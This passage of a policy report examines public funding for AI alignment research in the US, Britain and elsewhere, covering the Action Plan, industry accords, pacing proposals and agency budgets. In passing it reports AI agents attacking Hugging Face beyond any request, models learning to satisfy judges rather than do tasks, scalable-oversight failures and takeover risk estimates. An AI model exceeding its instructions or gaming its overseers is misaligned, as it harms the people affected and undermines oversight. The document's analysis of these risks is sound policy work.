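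Few people apply this argument consistently. The Action Plan also prioritizes investment in "new and transformative paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI", and predicting which of those will work is at least as hard as predicting which safety research will. Someone who trusts federal agencies to choose among those paradigms needs a specific reason to distrust their choices in interpretability research.

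Governments can hire people who understand the subject, as the US did with Christiano, and they can let outside scientists choose the projects. Otherwise lab managers often make the choice, and although they understand the technology very well, they also have products to sell. Alignment research is hard to judge, which is a good reason to use several funders with different tastes rather than one big programme under one director, but a weaker reason to spend nothing.

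### Interpretability in America's AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" as the tenth of 15 headings under the plan's first pillar, "Accelerate AI Innovation". The third pillar, on diplomacy and security, has a separate heading for evaluating national security risks in frontier models.

The section begins with an admission that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and makes it difficult to use in defence or wherever else lives are at stake. The text in AGORA recommends three actions:

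1. DARPA should lead a technology development programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with CAISI and the NSF.
2. The next National AI R&D Strategic Plan should give priority to fundamental advances in these areas.
3. Several agencies should organise a "hackathon" in which American academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security weaknesses.

The section specifies no funding amount for any of the three recommendations. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the whole plan and finds that a majority had made progress by 27 August 2026, but that overall result is weak evidence of progress on these three.

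The stated reason for the research affects which projects are likely to get money. A general and a person worried about losing control of AI both want to know what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation, and much of the same research would help both. But a general has less use for a theory of how to align systems far more capable than today's. If DARPA judges proposals by their value to defence, proposals for that kind of theory may score poorly.

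The word "priority" does not mean much here either, because the administration wants the same R&D plan to prioritise new paradigms in AI capability. The two kinds of research would compete inside one document, with no rule for which takes precedence. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, was dissatisfied soon after publication. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists interpretability among the gaps that may require a more active federal role. The three unfunded actions in the administration's plan can reasonably be called a modest response, though it is a little unfair to say that the plan overlooks the subject.

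Later government documents continued to include this research. A September 2025 White House memo on research priorities lists the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI systems, along with robustness and security, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). In August 2026 the administration published a National Security Science and Technology Strategy. The AI entries on its list of critical technologies include interpretability and control, as well as robotics, foundation models and autonomous command, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*.

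The United States has no separate national priority for safety research, but the federal government supports some of it in principle. Without reserved money, this support is easy to lose. An agency could spend its whole AI budget on robotics and foundation models and still be following the approved list.

The August strategy also contains a principle that advocates of public funding could use. Under it, agencies should complement private investment instead of competing with it, and the government should bear more of the cost where companies have less incentive to invest (MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*). The case for federal alignment research then depends heavily on how much of that research companies have an incentive to fund themselves. If they lack the incentive to fund research on rare or concealed failures, the administration's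 principle favours federal funding for it.

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The same day, he ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

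The agreement is one page long and has four layers:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
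4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law later. None of the steps sets a budget, staffing level or amount of compute for safety research. Companies are to monitor alignment with whatever methods they have, which are still unreliable, as the AuditBench results showed.

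The Accord could indirectly increase demand for research. A bad report from an auditor would give the board a reason to pay for better methods and give alignment more influence over what the company releases. But the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could choose an undemanding test. Townhall's Thayer wants outside evaluators to enforce his rule on compute and writes that the signatories agreed to embed them in their labs, but the Accord only requires companies to work with an auditor or evaluator.

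Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, fairly summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies do the safety work and pay for it, and the government encourages them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. It has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Its members adopted a charter on 15 October that gave them 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

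At that meeting the members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers. It will cover threats to computer systems and essential infrastructure, biological dangers, technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability", the closest of these subjects to alignment. The members did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

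Clayton has been most specific about incidents. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he describes incident reporting as a central priority and tells developers whose products hack a website, "If your product does that, you are responsible." If the government enforced that responsibility, labs would have a stronger commercial reason to prevent accidents, which would somewhat weaken one objection to relying on their incentives. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the Force may also let industry leaders create a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Such a body could pool money for shared research, but its reported purpose is to set standards.

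Democrats doubt that any of this will last. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Mandatory incident reporting is also one of the measures that Wiblin thinks might win a veto-proof majority in the new Congress. The Justice Department added its own task force in November, but its job is to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI (Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*).

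In early December, the Force had not yet made its recommendations, and Wasinger and Yang (2026) were trying to influence them in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*. The work the Force has announced so far includes assessing risks, collecting incident reports and following up the Accord, but no research programme. "Model control and accountability" is broad enough to include money for the DARPA programme in the Action Plan, but it could also lead only to a reporting form.

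## The case that the labs' own alignment research is the wrong thing to support

Some people think governments badly neglect AI safety but don't want them to give more support to frontier labs' alignment work. One group would prefer research that is more rigorous and independent of the companies. Another thinks the labs will run out of time before they run out of money, and wants AI development to slow down or stop. A third cares most about the harm AI already does, and wants public bodies to investigate that harm and hold companies accountable. Some people hold more than one of these views.

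### Resolution and the demand for rigour

Geoffrey Irving worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. In June 2026 he and six colleagues launched Resolution, a nonprofit originally called Sequent. It studies how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task. The founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. They want to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

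In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). The unconditional part alone is more than ten times CAISI's annual budget. The British institute's Alignment Project had just over £27 million in total support in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

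Resolution's founders describe most of the labs' methods as "essentially reactive". The methods work on today's models but give little insight into whether or when they will fail. Resolution wants reasons to expect good behaviour before anyone trains a superintelligence. Those reasons could come from a better science of how training data shapes a model, or from an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if training uses enough time and data.

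Mathematicians have proved guarantees like this for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and the founders don't expect to prove them for neural networks either. They hope to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. Even a successful proof wouldn't establish how much time and data a real system needs.

### Why methods that work now may stop working

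Irving's main worry is that people can still judge most of what today's models do. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he compared the problem to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. A model trained against human-level judgment could similarly learn to satisfy the judges instead of doing the task well.

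The labs plan to deal with this partly through scalable oversight, in which AI systems help supervise other AI systems. In one version, two models debate a question and a judge rewards the winner, in the hope that honesty is the better strategy. While at OpenAI, Irving hired the researcher Beth Barnes, who tested the idea with human debaters. They argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers.

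The dishonest debaters found that they could succeed with long, complicated arguments containing an error neither side could locate. The honest debater could only object that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the liar could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving says that nobody has a good solution to this and that other forms of scalable oversight could fail in the same way.

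He also doubts that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. Around 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

The Sparrow story is old, and more capable models may generalise better. Irving thinks the labs' mixture of methods could work. His argument shows that the labs lack strong evidence about superintelligence, but it is not evidence that they will fail. His own approach has a similar weakness, because a mathematical model of a superintelligence may leave out something important. Resolution accepts that its proofs will cover toy cases and that all its projects could fail. But experiments on current models and proofs about simplified ones are likely to go wrong in different ways, which is a good reason to fund both.

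Irving says the labs currently do hardly any theory. He attributes this to decades in which most progress in machine learning came from experiments. He could have tried to change this from inside a lab, but Resolution gives two reasons for staying out. Researchers who join a lab tend to get drawn into its urgent work on current models. And if alignment turns out to be very hard, "it is easier to be loud from the outside".

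But independence is a matter of degree. Resolution has a single funder for now. It expects that the OpenAI Foundation and people who get rich from Anthropic's stock market listing may soon give much more to AI safety, in which case the field's independent critics could come to depend on the labs' commercial success.

### What independent research needs from a government

Philanthropists can move faster than ministries. Resolution, for example, got its grant six weeks after the first conversation. For a government that wants more independent research, money may therefore not be the main thing missing. Resolution's founders say the field lacks experienced researchers, and that they may make the shortage worse by recruiting from the same small pool. They don't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. Public money for postdoctoral positions would fill that gap, although the benefits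 would come slowly.

Governments also have to keep the people they already have. Several of Resolution's founders came from the British team that ran the Alignment Project. Applications to the fund are closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Irving says he enjoyed the job and left for family reasons, and he wants more safety researchers to work in government. He argues that a public institute is closer to national security agencies and policymakers, and that some governments will only listen to other governments.

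Irving told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers should leave the labs for governments or nonprofits. Labs already employ many of them, so each one adds less there, and a lab would probably make up for some of the lost work. He has an interest in this conclusion because he is hiring, but the same reasoning adds to the worry that public grants to labs would replace private money.

### Time instead of money

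Extra research money may not help if competition keeps a lab from using what the researchers find. Irving expects that the training methods that work for alignment may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. Suppose the usual method trains a model in three months, a safer one takes nine, and a rival using the usual method is four months behind. A lab that chose the safer method would finish two months after its rival. A research grant would not change this, but a rule that held back both labs could.

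On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

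The letter's signatories do not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. OpenAI endorsed the letter because it thinks AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, according to the statement reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter is therefore good evidence that many people inside the labs want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they want to use it soon.

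Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly because investment in preventing risks is no longer enough unless that work has time to catch up. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to advance alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

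Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier lab would first give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so they could check training as well as finished models. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He also wants tighter controls on chips so that China cannot use the slowdown to overtake the United States.

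Amodei clearly sees some value in the labs' alignment research, since he wants to spend the extra time on it. He thinks time makes the research more valuable, so a government could reasonably support both the research and the extra time. His critics are less sure how the labs would use that time. Amodei (2026) followed up in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which gives principles for legislation and lists Anthropic's voluntary steps. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi responded by calling even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and arguing that the company's race to build superintelligence pushes other companies to race too.

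The governments whose help Amodei needs were unenthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, had suggested a smaller step, recommending that the United States use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

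### Minimum compute shares

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project tried to work out what the US government could do alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which came out about a week after the letter, sets out four options:

1. Temporarily stop all improvement of frontier models, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
2. Set minimum shares of compute for serving outside customers and for safety research, with suggested values of 70% and 25%.
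3. Allow companies to use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. Have independent assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and set a legal maximum.

The second option would leave 5% of compute for capability research, a severe cut for a lab like the one in Gan's model, which starts with 50%. Customers would be largely unaffected or better off, and the company could keep earning money from them.

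The AI Futures Project would use publication, rather than a regulator's judgment, to discourage companies from relabelling capability research as safety work. Companies would have to publish the results of everything they did with the safety compute, along with most of the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost of that research and share the benefit with all its competitors.

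Publication would also partly address the complaint about supporting labs, because outsiders could check and use the work. A company could meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits. But if researchers had to publish a lab's latest production code, they might avoid experimenting on it, which would make the results less relevant to the systems that matter most. The group suggests exceptions for code that reveals a model's design. It would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked.

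The paper argues that a legal maximum on risk would be better than fixed shares if a government could run it well. Fixed shares would add most of the extra time while models were still relatively weak, but time is more valuable later, when AI is both more dangerous and more useful for safety research. A limit on risk would also reward companies for using a safer but slower design. In the paper's illustration, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the limit could reduce this to around 40%. Each of three companies would then be allowed about a 1% risk per month, which the paper acknowledges is enormously high.

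Such a system would depend on assessors' judgment, so companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are cruder, but auditors can check them and they apply equally to everyone.

The usual objection to any of these rules is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models. The United States could therefore gain perhaps a year by acting alone, roughly the lower end of what Amodei asks for, while an international agreement might provide many years.

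### Halting development

The AI Futures Project's larger plan would use international coordination to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied AI risk for more than two decades, instead favours building the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, followed by an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development. More than 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to AI Safety Newsletter.

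The case for a halt is strongest if the first serious failure could be irreversible. Most engineers learn by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. If a misaligned system could take permanent control, nobody would get a second attempt, so it would make little sense to build a superintelligence before alignment was solved. Extra alignment research while labs kept to their present schedule would then reduce the risk of a project that should not go ahead.

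Stopping new training would mean giving up a great deal, because better models could do more and do it more cheaply. Irving accepts this, but he told 80,000 Hours that people have barely learned to use the models they have. He expects existing models would keep producing large economic gains even if all new training stopped.

A halt could also end badly. If companies kept buying chips while an agreement restricted their use, they could have a huge stock of unused computing power when the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project warns that progress could then be extremely fast. A long halt therefore needs dependable verification and some way to limit this stockpile.

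A government that agreed with any version of this view would fund auditors, diplomats and technology that can show what a data centre is doing, rather than more alignment research. These are poor substitutes for alignment research if governments never agree to slow down. But much of the work has to be done before an agreement, so it makes sense for a government to fund some verification research even if it thinks a halt is unlikely.

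### Present harms and accountability

An aligned system can still hurt people. Suppose a landlord uses an AI model to reject every applicant who once complained about repairs to a previous home, and the model does this without mistakes. The developer and the landlord both get what they intended. Better alignment research would not help the rejected applicants, because the model does not have to follow their intentions.

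Someone has to find out how employers, landlords, police forces and public agencies use AI systems and who is harmed as a result. The best argument for public research into these present harms is that neither the companies that sell the systems nor the customers who buy them have much reason to pay for it. Brookings came close to this position when it proposed a public testing institute in 2025.

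Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why anyone should let the industry regulate itself. When Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that a company with that much at stake should not decide how fast the industry moves, even if its leader is sincerely worried. This argument supports regulation more directly than it supports a research budget, though a regulator would need researchers who don't work for the companies.

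The choice between present and future harms is less sharp than it was a few years ago. The attack on Hugging Face was a present harm to a real company, and it happened because AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. Research into that attack would serve both people who worry about accountability and people who worry about losing control. Research on present harms also needs partly different staff from alignment research. A study of tenant screening, for example, mostly needs statisticians, lawyers and social scientists, so it would compete with alignment research for money more than for people.

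### Access to frontier models

The labs reply that only they can do some of the research, because they have the models. OpenAI made this argument in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. According to Business Today, it said that frontier developers are uniquely positioned to do work that requires advanced models and large amounts of compute. But OpenAI also called independent research "essential", partly because today's dominant methods might not scale. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* presents the grant as support for ideas that people can pursue outside the labs.

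A good defence of the labs' research is that an outside group cannot easily test a new training method on a lab's next model or monitor the agents the lab uses internally. Resolution agrees that people inside the labs are best placed to tackle some problems. It also expects outside access to get harder, because labs now hold back some of their strongest models for long periods and may not be free to share them.

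Outsiders can still do a lot with weaker models. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code can also start to praise dictators, which suggests that a model's good traits tend to occur together, as do its bad ones. Irving told 80,000 Hours that some of the research on this pattern used small, openly available models. AuditBench also used an open model. But if such research leads to a better training method, a lab still has to try it on its own systems and decide to adopt it.

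The access argument is a much weaker reason for governments to give labs money. A lab already has access to its own models, and a public grant would not improve that access. A government could do more by helping outsiders get access. Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's, so such arrangements are possible. Evaluators who are allowed only to check a company's practices would still need permission to run their own experiments.

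Public money could also help with security. Labs may refuse to share their best models with groups that cannot protect them, and Resolution cites the cost of good security as one reason to build a large organisation. A secure public facility, like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposed for an enlarged CAISI, could let several small groups study models that none of them could protect alone.

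## What governments spend on safety research and on AI capability

Governments rarely publish a figure for safety research, and almost never one for alignment research alone. Anyone comparing it with their other AI spending has to piece the numbers together from appropriations laws, press releases and contract records. Much of what governments describe as AI money pays for hospitals, laboratories and armies to use AI, rather than for capability research in the strict sense. Most available comparisons are therefore between safety research and public AI spending of every kind.

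The same programme can have several different spending figures. In the United States, the president requests an amount, Congress appropriates what may be a quite different amount, and an agency then obligates money by signing contracts or awarding grants. Press releases often give a total for several years, or for no stated period, which can look much bigger than an annual budget even if the yearly cost is the same.

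### How much money CAISI gets

CAISI is the American body that most resembles a safety institute. Published figures for its annual funding range from $10 million to $55 million, and the appropriations text for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) supports the lower one.

The confusion arises because the law does not specify an amount for CAISI. *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment* (2026), the law's text as published in the Congressional Record, gives NIST $1,249,239,000 for its main research account and leaves the details to an explanatory statement by the appropriations committees. Under Section 4, that statement has the same effect on how agencies divide the money as one agreed between the House and the Senate.

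The passage reproduced in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* requires NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement science. It provides up to $10 million for expanding NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, read the law the same way in an April letter to Congress. The group and 25 other organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, asked for more money for NIST and CAISI but named no amount (ARI, 2026).

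The president's request for fiscal year 2027 is also much closer to the lower figure. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, the administration wants to raise NIST's AI budget from $56 million to $73 million and CAISI's total to $27 million. About $16 million of the $17 million increase is for CAISI, and the rest for adjustments to the existing budget. This implies that CAISI now has about $11 million, slightly more than the maximum in the explanatory statement but far less than $55 million.

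About $11 million of the new money would pay for evaluations of the capabilities, weaknesses and national security threats of American and foreign AI systems. Another $5 million would go to researching frontier models and publishing the results, and also to "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST would get 34 new staff positions for its AI work. Some of these staff might study alignment, but the request reserves no money for it. Most of the increase looks likely to pay for tests of what models can do. These tests are safety research, but developers would learn little from them about how to make a model behave as intended.

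NIST's overall budget is a poor guide to how much its scientists have to spend. Its research account grew by $392 million in 2026, or almost half, but NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that $405.3 million went to projects that members of Congress had chosen for particular recipients. Funding for the laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, so CAISI had to expand within a smaller laboratory budget.

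In March 2024, under President Biden, NIST (2024) requested an extra $47.7 million for AI research, testing and standards in fiscal year 2025, but its laboratory budget stayed the same that year.

Congress may give CAISI a firmer legal basis before giving it much more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The centre would evaluate risks to national and economic security and help companies develop voluntary standards, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

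### AI for science and the wider research budget

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump had launched the previous November to use AI in scientific research. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities from more than 15 federal agencies. The Department of Energy selected 278 projects on the day of the announcement.

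The $5 billion total is 500 times CAISI's maximum for 2026, but this ratio is not very informative because the White House gave no period for the spending. If agencies spend the money over five years, it comes to $1 billion a year, and the ratio falls to 100.

It is also unclear how much of the $5 billion is new money. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that it will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee about the plan and said at the same hearing that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027. An agency could contribute to Genesis by funding an AI project in place of another project.

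Most of the money does not obviously buy capability research. The White House listed 18 scientific challenges, including finding the causes of childhood cancer, making the electricity grid more reliable and searching decades of data from space telescopes. An AI tool for any of these might not improve general-purpose models. But the list also includes work on more efficient chips, which could make AI cheaper to train and run.

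None of the 18 challenges is about making AI systems behave as intended. The closest is probably the early detection of biological threats, which counts as safety research only under a very broad definition. Another challenge would use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. An agent that cheated on a test could do serious damage, so the project's managers will presumably have to spend something on reliability, but that spending would be hard to find in a list of safety grants.

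The proposed cuts to ordinary science could matter more for alignment research than the Genesis money does. The president's request would give the NSF $4.0 billion in 2027, $4.8 billion less than in 2026. The science agencies covered by the same appropriations bill, mainly NASA and the NSF, would get $22.8 billion, a cut of 31.3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

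The request would cut NIST's budget by 53.8%, a figure that overstates the loss to its research. About two thirds of the cut comes from not repeating one-off research and construction projects that Congress chose for 2026. Much of the rest comes from closing a programme that advises small manufacturers. Unusually, NIST's AI work would get an increase, while its budgets for quantum technology and biotechnology would each fall by about a third.

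The NSF matters here because it funds more university research in computer science than any other federal agency. Professors and doctoral students who study how neural networks generalise may depend on NSF funding without belonging to any programme with "safety" in its name.

Raising CAISI's funding to $27 million would add about $16 million a year. The proposed cut to the NSF is about 300 times as large. If just 0.33% of the lost NSF money would have paid for safety research, the cut would cancel out the CAISI increase. I don't know of a reliable estimate of the true share, but 0.33% is a small share for the country's main funder of academic computer science.

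Congress probably won't cut as deeply as the president asked. In 2026 it rejected a similar proposal and gave the NSF $8.75 billion. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) puts the House proposal for 2027 at $7 billion for the NSF, a cut of about $1.75 billion (20%), and around $1 billion for NIST. If Congress also approved the increase for CAISI, safety research would lose funding overall only if more than about 1% of the money cut from the NSF would have gone to it.

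Even a generous appropriation doesn't guarantee that researchers get the money. Committee members asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and large differences between planned spending and what the agency had allocated in 2026. He said he wasn't aware of the details. Kovac also describes a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal funding. Thousands of scientists have criticised it. Losing expert review would be a particular problem for alignment research, because even specialists find its results hard to judge.

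Defence research would not make up the difference. The administration asked to raise defence spending by 42%, to over $1.5 trillion, but to cut basic defence research by $3 billion and applied defence research by $1 billion. *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that private money cannot replace public funding for basic research. This probably applies to theoretical alignment research too.

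The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which provides academics with computing power and other tools, could help alignment researchers directly. Congress gave it $30 million in 2026, three times CAISI's maximum. But the pilot is open to AI research in general, so it funds safety research only to the extent that safety researchers apply and are granted access.

### Defence's share of AI contracts

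The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the value of US federal AI contracts, according to Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026). *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* covers 1,743 new federal contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 and had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description.

The Defense Department's 98.9% share is of potential value, which is the most the government could pay. The contracts had a total potential value of $91.8 billion, including $90.7 billion in Defense Department contracts. But the government had obligated only $7.2 billion, about 8% of the potential total. Most of the potential value is in contracts that price each order separately, so the department can sign a contract with a very high ceiling and then order very little.

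The Defense Department accounts for about 76% of the contracts by number, or 1,319 out of 1,743. Its share of potential contract value rose from 76% in the 2022 edition of the study to 95% in the 2024 edition. The Department of Health and Human Services had the second most contracts in 2026, with a potential value of $138 million.

These contracts mainly show what the government buys, so they are limited evidence of what research it supports. The count includes a contract to install a chatbot on an army base but not a university grant to study deception in language models. The search also misses any contract whose description does not mention AI. Still, the concentration of spending affects which agency has the most influence as a customer. If the Defense Department required suppliers to show that their models had passed an independent search for hidden aims, the requirement could cover most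 of the federal market by value. A civilian agency that did the same would be a much less important customer to most suppliers.

### Britain's institute and its grant fund

Britain spends much more on its AI Security Institute than the United States spends on CAISI, although the British economy is less than a seventh the size. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which would therefore be roughly $80 million (about £60 million) a year. Only part of that budget pays for alignment research.

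The Alignment Project is the clearest example of a government programme dedicated to alignment research. It has just over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of around £450,000 each. This is a one-off total, so it is not directly comparable with the institute's annual budget. Some of it may also come out of that budget, so adding the two could count some money twice.

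Only part of the £27 million fund is public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, so British taxpayers are contributing at most £21.4 million, and probably less, since the fund has other outside supporters. The government still deserves some credit for persuading a frontier lab to pay for research outside the company.

A second round of grants looks unlikely, so researchers who built a team with the fund's money may have to find another funder or let people go. Letting them go would waste part of the investment, because most of the value of training someone for two years comes afterwards.

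Funding researchers abroad makes the programme more useful but perhaps harder to defend at home. The best person to work on a problem may well live outside Britain, and methods developed elsewhere work in Britain too. But a treasury minister can reasonably ask why British taxpayers should pay for research that benefits everyone who uses AI. Suppose a £20 million programme produces £200 million of benefits worldwide, 5% of which go to people in Britain. Britain would lose £10 million, even though the world as a whole would gain £180 million. If ten countries in the same position each contributed £2 million, every one of them would gain more than it spent.

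The government's compute roadmap of July 2025 promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030, and the Alignment Project's total funding is 1.4% of that. If the AI Security Institute kept its present budget for five years, it would spend about £300 million, or 15% of the compute money. Neither comparison is quite fair, because a public supercomputer can run alignment experiments and the Alignment Project gives researchers access to computing.

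Public contracts are the best available proxy for spending on adoption. Stanford HAI puts British public commitments to AI contracts at $454.4 million in 2024, 28% of the total since 2013. Spending is growing quickly, so an average over the whole period would greatly understate current spending. The institute's budget of roughly $80 million is about 18% of the 2024 contracts.

### How other countries compare

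For AI safety, the European Union relies more on regulation than on a research budget. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 builds on InvestAI, an initiative that aims to raise €200 billion in public and private investment for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The €200 billion is therefore not a government budget. In 2025 the EU's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing the risks of advanced models, to support enforcement of the AI Act rather than general research. The EU also funds research through its ordinary science programmes, and some of that research is presumably relevant to safety.

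Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in European public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion from Britain, $505 million from Germany and $320 million from France. Germany committed 40% of its total in 2024. The figures do not separate safety from other AI spending.

China is the hardest country to assess. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through the economy, but it also calls for better safety and mentions the dangers of opaque models and false outputs. It includes no budget for research on these problems. CSIS notes that China raised its appropriations for basic science by 16.3% and requires its largest state companies to invest their own revenue in research. That requirement makes it hard to separate public from private money. When a state-owned telecoms company trains a language model because the government told it to, the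 spending could be counted as either.

By 2025, China had 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers, compared with 41 in North America and 44 in Europe and Central Asia, according to Stanford HAI. These counts don't reflect how large each machine is or what it is used for, so they are weak evidence about capability research and no evidence about safety.

Canada offers the clearest comparison because its government announced both sums in one package. In April 2024 it promised C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing and C$50 million, about 2% of the total, for a Canadian AI safety institute. The institute's money covers five years, so it averages C$10 million a year, somewhat less than the US CAISI gets.

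Singapore's 2024 budget promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, talent and industry. The country's safety institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, which the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million. That is about 5% of the budget figure, but the two sums cover different periods, and the centre also works on privacy technology.

| Country | Strategy or programme | Public money for AI | Public money for safety research | Period | Is safety research a named priority? |
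|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan, 2025 | More than $5 billion for AI in science (total) | Up to $10 million for CAISI (annual) | AI in science: not stated. CAISI: fiscal year 2026 | Interpretability, control and robustness are, without a budget |
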